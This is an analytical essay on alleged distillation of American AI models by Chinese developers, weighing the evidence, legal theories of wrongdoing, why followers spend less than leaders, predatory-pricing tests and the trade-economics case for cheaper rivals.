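When ASCII.jp reported Kratsios' accusation, Moonshot had not officially commented on whether it used Fable to develop K3.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the American accusations had no evidence or legal backing and amounted to a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson did not name Moonshot or K3, or say that no Chinese developer had trained on output from American models. CSET, which translated the statement, read it more broadly, as a flat rejection of the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

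The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, apparently as a sign of independent work. But distillation would explain a short interval equally well, because it can begin the day a model goes on sale.

Chinese officials took a softer line in private. In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

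### Whether copying is the main cause of the catch-up

The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS makes the fullest public case that distillation matters a great deal, based partly on the volume of data. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges of February totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. CNAS concludes that the February total, even divided among the three companies, exceeds R1's examples "by orders of magnitude".

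An equal division gives each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, or about one order of magnitude more. But the real division was very unequal. If exchanges were of similar length across the three campaigns, MiniMax got 120 billion to 325 billion tokens, and DeepSeek, with 150,000 exchanges, got 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion, less than it had used for R1. The comparison therefore supports CNAS's point for MiniMax and, less strongly, for Moonshot. The February figures do not support it for DeepSeek, though the September count for DeepSeek is 80 times as high.

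CNAS also argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it brought them nothing. This is persuasive evidence that distillation is worth doing, but it doesn't establish how much distillation helps. Buying answers costs far less than training a frontier model, so even a small benefit could justify the expense, and a developer would make the same effort whether distillation saved it three weeks or a year.

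The remaining evidence from CNAS is suggestive. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models. Epoch AI found real improvements on particular benchmarks in some publicly available distilled models.

Toner thinks it unlikely that distillation is the sole or even the primary factor. It replaces or speeds up some steps in training, chiefly making training data, but a developer still has to design the model, pretrain it and run the reinforcement learning. She thinks that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, are at least as important, and that Chinese researchers are innovative. When she testified in April 2026, the largest public count was 16 million exchanges. The count for Alibaba alone is now more than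 nine times that, which is a reason to give distillation somewhat more weight than she did.

The Chinese developers' engineering supports her view. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on text and images together, and taught it to direct agents working in parallel. Z.ai trained GLM-5 by reinforcement learning in three stages, first for reasoning, then for multi-step tasks with tools, then for general use. A teacher model's answers can be used in this kind of training but can't replace it. K3's first place in front-end coding is also hard to explain by imitation alone, since a model that only imitates has no obvious way to outperform all its teachers.

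Nobody has measured how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation, and CNAS explains why. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They also can't work it out from test scores. Chinese models do relatively well in science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. This pattern would appear if science and programming were easier to distil, but also if Chinese developers had concentrated on skills that sell. In October 2026 the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, still called the effectiveness and cost of distillation unresolved.

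It isn't even clear what it would mean to say that a share of a model's ability was copied. Interconnects gives the example of a developer that uses a GPT model to make training data for a small program that converts PDF files to text. The developer runs the program on a large collection of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the output. GPT helped, but few people would call the new model a copy of it. Indirect copying makes the share harder still to define. Once a Chinese developer has distilled Claude and published the resulting model's weights, others can distil that model without using Claude. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers have less need of Claude or GPT.

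A clearer question is how many months the lag would grow if the copying stopped. Well-run companies go to great trouble to copy, which suggests that the lag would grow. But Chinese progress would not halt, because these developers do more than copy. The official's "main reason" is a judgement about where the effect falls between those limits, and nobody outside the developers can check it.

### The compounding-error argument

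One argument that copying can achieve only limited results comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from demonstrations. A student model trained on a teacher's answers sees only situations the teacher encountered. Once the student does something the teacher would not have done, it is in a situation its training didn't cover and is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose the student departs from the teacher with probability *e* at each step of a task, independently of the other steps. It stays with the teacher for one step with probability 1 − *e*, and for all *T* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^T. The chance of at least one departure is therefore

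1 − (1 − e)^T

With *e* at 1 per cent, the student has just under a 10 per cent chance of departing from its teacher at least once in 10 steps, and a 63 per cent chance in 100. Keeping the chance at 10 per cent over 1,000 steps would require an *e* of about 1 in 9,500. A student could therefore do nearly as well as its teacher on short questions and far worse on jobs that take hours. K3's results fit this pattern, since it did well in many published tests but got only about halfway through the simulated network attack. A lack of hacking skill would also explain the second result.

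The formula gives the chance of a departure, which need not be a failure, since there are many good ways to write a program. A student that makes a mistake may also correct it, for example after a test fails. Real errors aren't independent either, and they tend to cluster in the hard parts of a task.

More importantly, the argument applies only to a student trained purely by imitation. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains the student on its own attempts, including those that have diverged from what the teacher would do. The teacher can help by grading those attempts, and Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading. So the argument shows why imitation alone won't produce a reliable agent for long tasks, but distillation may still contribute a lot to a model that gets both kinds of training.

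The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. The investor Kevin Xu, whom Interconnects cites, concludes that distillation may benefit the leading labs, because companies that depend on it will never learn to take the lead, and cutting them off might force them to learn.

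### What kind of wrong it is

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Whether a particular case is wrongful depends on how the developer got the other model's answers and what terms it had agreed to.

The clearest wrong is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do so unless the customer has permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Toner reports that all three American labs judged that the campaigns breached their terms. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The labs have also rarely enforced the rule. Interconnects identifies only one prominent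 case before the Chinese ones in which a lab restricted a corporate customer over it.

The more serious charge is fraud in gaining access. Anthropic alleges that resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. If so, they wronged Anthropic and the cards' owners, whatever anyone later did with the model's answers. How much blame a developer bears for using those resellers depends on what it knew and arranged. Lambert also distinguishes the alleged conduct from distillation itself, and would call it abuse or jailbreaking, which means getting a model to reveal what its developer meant to withhold. He fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will discredit a technique that researchers everywhere need.

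Copyright gives the labs little help. American law protects works with a human author, and an answer a model writes by itself has none. Even where a person contributed enough to own the text, copyright covers the wording, and the student model mostly learns a skill from it.

A trade-secret claim is possible but untested. Toner says that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court could treat that as acquiring a secret by improper means. But the labs sell their models' answers to millions of customers, and American law generally allows a buyer to work out how a product was made by studying it. The claim looks stronger for the step-by-step reasoning that labs hide.

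If Anthropic's account is right, the Chinese developers also wronged their own customers by sending customers' questions, along with names, passwords and company data, to an American company without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic thinks this probably breached privacy laws and the developers' own terms.

### The charge of double standards

The leading labs trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without permission. One objection is that they therefore have no standing to complain when others learn from their work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay authors to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

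One answer, that a victim's past conduct doesn't excuse the person who wrongs him, is true but only helps if distillation is a wrong, which the critics dispute. Another is that a distilled model competes directly with the model it was trained to imitate, while a chatbot doesn't replace a novel. Translators and stock photographers would not find this convincing, since models do compete with them.

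The best answer is to judge learning separately from access. In a 2025 case brought by authors, a judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Under the same rule, anyone could train on a model's outputs if they had obtained them honestly, but pirating books and using fraudulent accounts would both be wrong. A lab that accepts this rule can object to the false accounts and the breach of contract, but it can't also claim that learning from its output is theft.

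Beijing says that American companies distil Chinese models too. This is accurate, but it is a weaker charge than the American one because those companies mostly use open-weight models, which their developers chose to publish and license.

In court, OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly." CNAS defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary, so an American company could do the same thing and fall outside the definition. Musk's answer doesn't establish that xAI used false accounts, which could be a difference between its case and Moonshot's. If there is no such difference, the complaint against Moonshot in particular has to rest on national security, because xAI would have wronged OpenAI in the same way under property or contract law.

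## Why following costs less than leading

A follower that copied nothing would still spend less than the lab it followed. It arrives later, when the same capability takes less computation to reach, and it can skip experiments that others have already seen fail. It may also have learned to use chips efficiently because it had too few of them. State support or selling at a loss can lower its prices further without making its models cheaper to develop. Of these factors, only subsidies and sales below cost raise a question of unfair pricing, so it matters how much of the price difference comes from the others.

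### Arriving later

Training a model takes a certain amount of compute, meaning the total number of calculations the chips perform. Better algorithms and better data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, a follower that arrives *m* months late needs this share of the leader's original compute:

g^(−m/12)

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. Over that time, the compute needed to reach the same capability would fall to 53 per cent of the original amount if it falls threefold a year, or to 35 per cent if it falls sixfold.

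By then the leader has moved on, usually to a larger model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.6 times over seven months. If we take the follower's compute as a share of what the leader used for the earlier model and divide it by 2.6, we get its share of what the leader is using now.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of the original compute, seven months later | Share of the compute in the leader's newest model |
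|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 67% | 26% |
| 3-fold | 53% | 21% |
| 6-fold | 35% | 14% |
| 10-fold | 26% | 10% |
| 50-fold | 10% | 4% |

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), many Chinese developers have about a tenth of the leading labs' compute and are unlikely to make up for this at the frontier. But they may not need to make up for it to stay seven months behind. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a tenth of the leader's compute is roughly enough. The comparison is inexact because the tenfold gap is between total compute budgets, while the table covers single training runs. Still, it suggests that developing models later could explain much of what these developers achieve with so little compute.

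The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, all between about 3 and 4, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of AI, suggests the rate might be much higher. It tracks the least compute with which any model so far has reached each capability level. Reaching an existing capability level with less compute is close to what a follower does, so the higher figure may be the more relevant one, provided the benchmark scores behind it reflect real ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' capacity to restrain AI,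 gives the range as 3 to 60.

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Each one requires a model's training compute, capability and release date, and developers often keep the compute secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable. More elaborate statistical methods tend to assume that all labs have equally good software on any given date. Epoch AI relays a criticism that this assumption alone could make one of its estimates up to nine times too fast.

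A follower with a small computing budget may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes, both of which save more compute at larger scales. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer, which today's language models use, and they found a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold.

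Better data has the opposite effect, and it makes arriving later harder to distinguish from copying. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the measured gains, and distillation is one way to get it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which a competitor has already paid for if the teacher is its model.

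Chips get cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, enough to cut the cost of a given amount of compute by another 21 per cent over seven months. But the gains came mostly from Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which American export controls make hard for Chinese developers to get.

### Skipping failed experiments

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went on trials at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. A follower that knew exactly what to build could in principle avoid about nine-tenths of the $5 billion.

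If followers skip many experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of leaders'. Going by the companies' stock-exchange filings, final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but it drops to about 12 per cent without its video models, and Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the result inconclusive because the comparison covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

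The share is also a poor measure of the saving, because a follower's final runs are cheaper too. If its spending on experiments and on final runs fell by the same factor, the share would not change. Z.ai spent about $190 million on research compute other than final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Part of that difference must reflect what each could afford, but Z.ai could hardly have stayed within months of the frontier on a twenty-fourth of the money if it had needed to discover everything itself. Just knowing that something works saves a lot of searching. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

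Economists have measured the same saving in older industries. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, which Mansfield later summarised in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, imitating a product cost 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took 70 per cent of the time. But for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what innovation had. For one in seven it was no cheaper, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that rivals could not obtain.

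Followers in AI seem to save far more than 35 per cent. But the 1981 figures cover the full cost of bringing a product to market, including factories and the start of manufacturing. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is the data centres that serve its customers, and a follower has to pay for those much as a leader does.

### What DeepSeek's figures cover

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is for V3, the base model from which it made R1. DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour. R1's reinforcement learning added about $294,000. Taboga compares these sums with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Investors briefly concluded that AI would need far fewer chips.

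Willison pointed out that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. Much of that difference comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens. By that estimate, Llama needed 11 times as much compute as V3.

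The dollar figures, however, differ by a factor of 30. The remaining factor of nearly 3 comes from the price assigned to an hour of chip time. Llama's $170 million works out to about $5.50 an hour. At DeepSeek's $2 an hour, Llama would have cost $62 million.

DeepSeek's reported hours are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. To finish in the reported hours, each chip would have had to perform about 3.3 × 10^14 calculations a second, a third of the peak speed that Denain and Wu give for the H800. They assume that developers usually achieve 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in this kind of work, so DeepSeek's result would be near the top of that range, which is good but plausible. This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count.

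The sum's omissions are a bigger problem. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and a rental price for chips doesn't cover salaries or buying data. heise online's *DeepSeek*, which cites a cost breakdown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total bill. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* agrees, but puts more of the blame on the public's reading of the number than on DeepSeek. If final training runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute bill for V3 and R1 would have been $26 million to $61 million. Even the upper figure is little more than 1 per cent of OpenAI's research compute bill for 2024.

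### Engineering under scarcity

V3 and Kimi K3 are both good examples of what developers can do when they are short of chips. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. One of the changes lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers, whereas most models add them all up. In Moonshot's experiments, this change gave the same performance with 20 per cent less training compute.

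These achievements are real, but they don't obviously give Chinese developers an advantage over the leading labs. Kimi K2 came out about a year before K3, and a 2.5-fold gain in a year is no faster than most estimates of the field's general pace. Moonshot also publishes many of its methods, so the leading labs can use them. Epoch AI argues that a technique that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute. It accepts that having little compute may push a developer to try riskier ideas that save a lot of it. But testing ideas also takes compute, and OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, came up with the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Good engineering is probably necessary for a follower to keep up on a small budget, but arriving later does more to explain why a small budget is enough.

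### Token prices and the cost of a job

The price buyers pay need not track what the developer spent. K3 also shows how much the price per token can differ from the cost of a finished job. Taboga compares the token prices of K3 and its competitors with the cost of running each model through the full Artificial Analysis test suite in July 2026.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Relative to K3 | Cost of the full suite | Relative to K3 |
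|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 1.0 | $2,437 | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 3.3 | $5,631 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | 1.7 | $3,753 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 2.0 | $3,443 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 0.3 | $712 | 0.3 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the suite on K3 cost only 29 per cent less. K3 used about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models, and these made up four-fifths of its bill. Token price and total cost are closer in some other comparisons. Axios reported that K3 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8, which is the difference in token price. The difference in the cost of running the suite was 35 per cent. K3 was 3.4 times as expensive as GLM-5.2 on either measure.

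The saving over Sol may be even smaller. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, which also uses data from Artificial Analysis, gives an average cost per task of $0.95 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a difference of 9 per cent. Fable 5 costs $2.75 and GLM-5.2 costs $0.47. The article's output speed for K3 is almost twice the one Taboga reports, so the two sources probably used measurements from different days or settings.

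A buyer should care about the cost of a correct result, because a cheap model that often fails can be expensive once someone has to check and redo its work. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, against 57 for K3 and 59 for Sol, so part of its lower price reflects lower quality. The July prices are also out of date. By mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed tests of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then topped its capabilities index.

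Moonshot nonetheless changed its strategy with K3. Luong found that Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026, assuming three input tokens for every output token. That was a quarter of the price of GPT-5.2, which had the same index score. By the same formula, K3 costs $6.00, five times as much as K2.5.

### State support and losses

Chinese governments subsidise AI in several ways. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Governments also pay part of what users spend on models, buy model licences outright, and fund start-ups. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI.

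Cheap power can't explain much of the price difference. If electricity were, hypothetically, a fifth of a data centre's running costs, halving the power bill would lower the total by a tenth. Much of the subsidised capacity also sits idle, with data centres in the three regions running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies and Z.ai seems to rent most of its own, so a discount on power reaches them only if the cloud companies pass it on.

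Subsidies to users let a developer charge its normal price while the customer pays less, so they increase sales in China without lowering the price for American buyers. Luong links the developers' aggressive pricing partly to customers in China, who are less willing to pay for software. At least six serious developers compete for these customers, so prices would probably be low even without state support.

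Losses don't prove that a developer is selling below cost. Epoch AI names research as the main reason AI companies, including American ones, are not yet profitable. Research is a fixed cost that doesn't rise with the number of tokens sold, so a developer can make money on every token and still lose money overall.

### Whether the prices are predatory

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out competitors, then raising prices once they have gone. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Brooke Group* in 1993, a complainant must show that the seller priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later. If the seller can't recover them, buyers simply benefit from the lower prices. European law doesn't require proof of recovery, but its rule covers only dominant firms, and no Chinese developer is close to dominance in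 Europe.

Prices for access to Chinese models are probably not below the cost of serving them. The best evidence is that some independent companies hosting open-weight models charged less than Z.ai for Z.ai's own GLM-5. These companies have no reason to lose money on behalf of a Chinese developer, though some may be spending investors' money to win customers. Moonshot's conduct doesn't fit predatory pricing either. A company trying to drive out competitors by underpricing them needs enough capacity to serve their customers, and Moonshot ran short within days of launching K3.

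The weights are free, so their price is below the average cost of developing them. But American courts usually compare price with the costs that rise with sales, and those are close to zero here because another download costs the developer almost nothing.

It would be harder to show that a developer could recover its losses. Suppose it loses $1 billion a year for three years and then has annual sales of $2 billion at competitive prices. Ignoring interest, it would have to charge 50 per cent above the competitive price for the next three years, without losing any customers, to recover the $3 billion. It would first need to drive out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose revenues are far larger than its own, and the other Chinese developers, who would otherwise benefit from the higher prices without incurring the earlier losses.

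Developers have practically no way to recover the cost of developing a model once they publish its weights. If the developer raises its price, customers can move to another host, and as Taboga notes of R1, the cost of renting chips then limits what any host can charge. Customers who objected to Moonshot's fivefold price rise with K3 could go on using K2.5, so the rise does not necessarily show that Moonshot has begun to recover its costs.

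A developer could still publish its weights for a few years, win a large following and then keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max Preview. It could then charge extra only for the improvement over the best free model. It could charge more as that free model aged, unless another developer published a newer one. The developer could conceivably recover its costs this way, but only if every close competitor left the market or closed its models too.

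The Chinese state might not try to recover its losses. Luong argues that wide use of Chinese models could give China influence over technical standards and a supply of industrial data, and a government might think this worth a permanent loss. Antitrust law doesn't cover this case, because it requires a prospect of recovering the losses through later monopoly prices. Anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, the usual remedies for subsidised imports, don't require recovery, but governments designed them for goods that cross a border, and downloaded weights don't pass through customs.

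## The case that cheaper rivals are a gain

Chinese developers probably charge enough to cover the cost of serving their models, so there is little reason to treat their low prices as a trap. The case for welcoming them is the ordinary argument for competition:

1. New entrants lower prices and give buyers more models to choose from.
2. Buyers gain more from this than the leading labs lose.
3. The gain spreads to companies that build on the models, to researchers and to poorer countries.
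4. The world is therefore better off for having fast followers.

The second premise is the least obvious, and invented numbers make it easier to check.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab sells access to its model at $10 per unit of work, and each unit costs $2 to serve. Buyers take 100 units at $10 and would take 200 at $2, with demand following a straight line between those points. The lab has no reason to charge less than $10, because that is its most profitable price. Another developer then publishes the weights of an equally good model, hosting companies compete to serve it, and the price falls to $2.

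Buyers save $8 on each of the 100 units they were already buying, or $800 in total. The lab loses the same $800, because it no longer makes a profit on any sale. The lower price also leads buyers to take another 100 units. These are worth between $2 and $10 each to their buyers, or $6 on average, and cost $2, so buyers gain another $400. Altogether, buyers gain $1,200 and the lab loses $800. The world's net gain of $400 comes entirely from the extra use, since the other $800 moves from the lab to its customers.

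The lab's own country loses the $800 and gains whatever part of the $1,200 goes to its residents, so it comes out ahead only if they get more than two thirds. If they get half, the country has a net loss of $200, even though the world has a net gain of $400.

The two-thirds threshold applies only if the price falls all the way to cost. With the same demand and costs, other outcomes are possible.

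| Outcome | Buyers gain | Lab loses | Follower earns | World gains | Share of buyers' gain the lab's country needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls to $2 | $1,200 | $800 | $0 | $400 | Over 67% |
| Price falls to $6, lab keeps all sales | $500 | $200 | $0 | $300 | Over 40% |
| Price falls to $6, follower takes half the sales | $500 | $500 | $300 | $300 | Cannot gain |
| Lab's customers stay at $10, follower sells only to new ones at $2 | $400 | $0 | $0 | $400 | Any |

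A follower that only forces the lab to cut its price is much better for the lab's country than one that also takes the lab's customers. In the last row, nobody loses, because the follower serves only people who would not have paid $10.

The buyers' gain in the example includes the extra profit companies expect from using a model, because what they will pay already reflects it. It doesn't include benefits to others, such as a new way of working that a company's competitors pick up. The example also leaves out suppliers' profits. Serving another 100 units costs $200, much of which would go to chipmakers and cloud companies. If $100 of that were profit for companies in the lab's country, users there would need only 58 per cent of the buyers' gain for the country to come out ahead. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, and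 concludes that cheaper models increased total use and with it the demand for chips.

The most serious omissions are research and security. The lab might have spent its $800 developing the next model, and cheaper models now could do more harm than good if they slow later progress or make attacks easier.

### A gain for the world and a loss for one country

Economists had a similar argument in 2004, when Americans worried about losing work to China and India. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, used a small model to show that free trade could fail to raise American income in the long run, depending on what happened abroad. Several prominent economists had been saying that a long-run gain was certain whatever happened abroad.

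His United States has 100 workers and his China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. People in both countries spend half their income on each good, and he measures a country's income as the square root of the product of the two quantities it consumes. Without trade, the United States divides its workers evenly, makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, and has an income of √(100 × 25) = 50, or 0.5 per head. With trade, each country makes only the good it is relatively better at. The United States makes 200 units of good 1, China makes 200 of good 2, and they trade half their output to each other, which doubles both countries' incomes.

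Samuelson then considers two separate cases, one in which China gets better at making the good it exports and one in which it gets better at making the good the United States exports. His assumptions give these incomes per head.

| Situation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Trade, after China becomes 4 times as productive in good 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
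| Trade, after China becomes 16 times as productive in good 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Progress in good 2 helps Americans because it makes their imports cheaper. Trade was worthwhile because the two countries differed, and progress in good 1 removes that difference, so the United States loses all its gains from trade. China gains more than the United States loses, so total world income rises from 200 to 250.

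Frontier AI is an American export, so Chinese progress in it resembles the harmful case. Samuelson wrote that such progress could come "by imitation or home ingenuity". On this argument, the loss is the same however much the Chinese developers copied.

But the model doesn't support a ban on Chinese products. Once China has improved at good 1, American income is 0.5 with or without trade, and closing the border can't bring back the lost exports. Samuelson warned that a country defending itself in this way would often be "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". The model does give the United States a selfish reason to prevent China's progress, even though the world as a whole would be poorer. It also isn't a close match for AI, because Samuelson set aside temporary profits from monopolies on knowledge, which are much of what the leading labs stand to lose.

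Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan (2004), in *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, agreed that growth abroad can help or harm a country, and noted that Harry Johnson had shown this formally in the 1950s, when Europeans were worried about American growth. But they argued that people were confusing whether a country loses when its trading partners acquire new skills with whether it loses by buying services from them. A country can be worse off because a rival has caught up and still do better by buying from that rival than by refusing to.

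They also recalled the argument that Japanese competition in the 1980s would push American carmakers to cut waste and adopt better production methods. Chinese commentators now make a similar argument about AI. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted by the state-run Global Times, warned that shielding American firms from Chinese competition could weaken them. So far there is only slight evidence that this competition is pushing American AI firms to improve. A few days after Kimi K3 was released and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. But Anthropic must have been developing that model long before. At most, K3 can have brought the release forward, and Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms that it did.

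Ten years before this exchange, Paul Krugman had attacked the idea of national "competitiveness" in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994). He argued that countries, unlike companies, can't go out of business, and that their rivals are also their customers and suppliers. He accepted that a country could lose if its exports fell in price relative to its imports, but found that this had done little to hold back American living standards, which depended far more on productivity growth at home.

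Krugman's point about scale still applies. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $105 billion a year, about a third of 1 per cent of American output, so losing even a large part of their foreign sales would barely change the average American's income. That could change if AI becomes a much larger part of the economy. Krugman was also writing about living standards, and his argument doesn't cover military power.

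### Whether rivals have lowered prices

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They found strong competition to serve open-weight models. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Even when a closed model has several sellers, they can all charge the same price. Claude Sonnet 4 cost the same from Anthropic as it did through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

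Accounts of the study disagree about how much cheaper the open models were. The usual figure is that closed models cost six times as much, but Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article for MIT's business school, also gives prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of eight. Both ratios come from the original paper. The first covers the whole period, when the average price of open models was 15.66 per cent of the average for closed ones, or about a sixth. The second uses average prices for the summer. Both are weighted by usage and cover only input tokens. Eastwood mistakenly says that closed models cost "87% more". Open models cost 87 per cent less, which means closed ones cost about 700 per cent more.

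It is less clear that this competition has forced the leading labs to charge less. Nagle and Yue think it probably restrains their prices, but found that prices within each model family hardly changed during the study. OpenAI's newest models have since become more expensive. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in November 2025, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30 the following July. Sol is a much better model, so the price of a given level of capability may still have fallen, but a customer who always buys the leader's best model has seen no price cut. So far, cheap rivals have mainly benefited customers who switched to them or who would otherwise have used less AI.

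### The 25-billion-dollar estimate

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much buyers could save by switching. For each week from June to August 2025, they checked whether any open model outscored a given closed model on a benchmark and cost less. If one did, they recalculated the bill as if all of the closed model's usage had moved to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions and programming. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but buyers used GPT-4.1 far more.

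They repeated the calculation with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the open models that qualified. The savings ranged from 57 to 80 per cent of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6 per cent. They then applied that median to the whole market for model access. They estimated this market at $35.1 billion for 2025 by projecting forward a survey from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. The result is a saving of $24.8 billion a year, usually rounded to $25 billion. Other savings rates and estimates of market size give figures from $20 billion to $48 billion.

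Buyers could have made these savings but didn't. To estimate what open models were already saving people, Nagle and Yue calculated how much more users of those models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. They put the savings at between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the headline figure.

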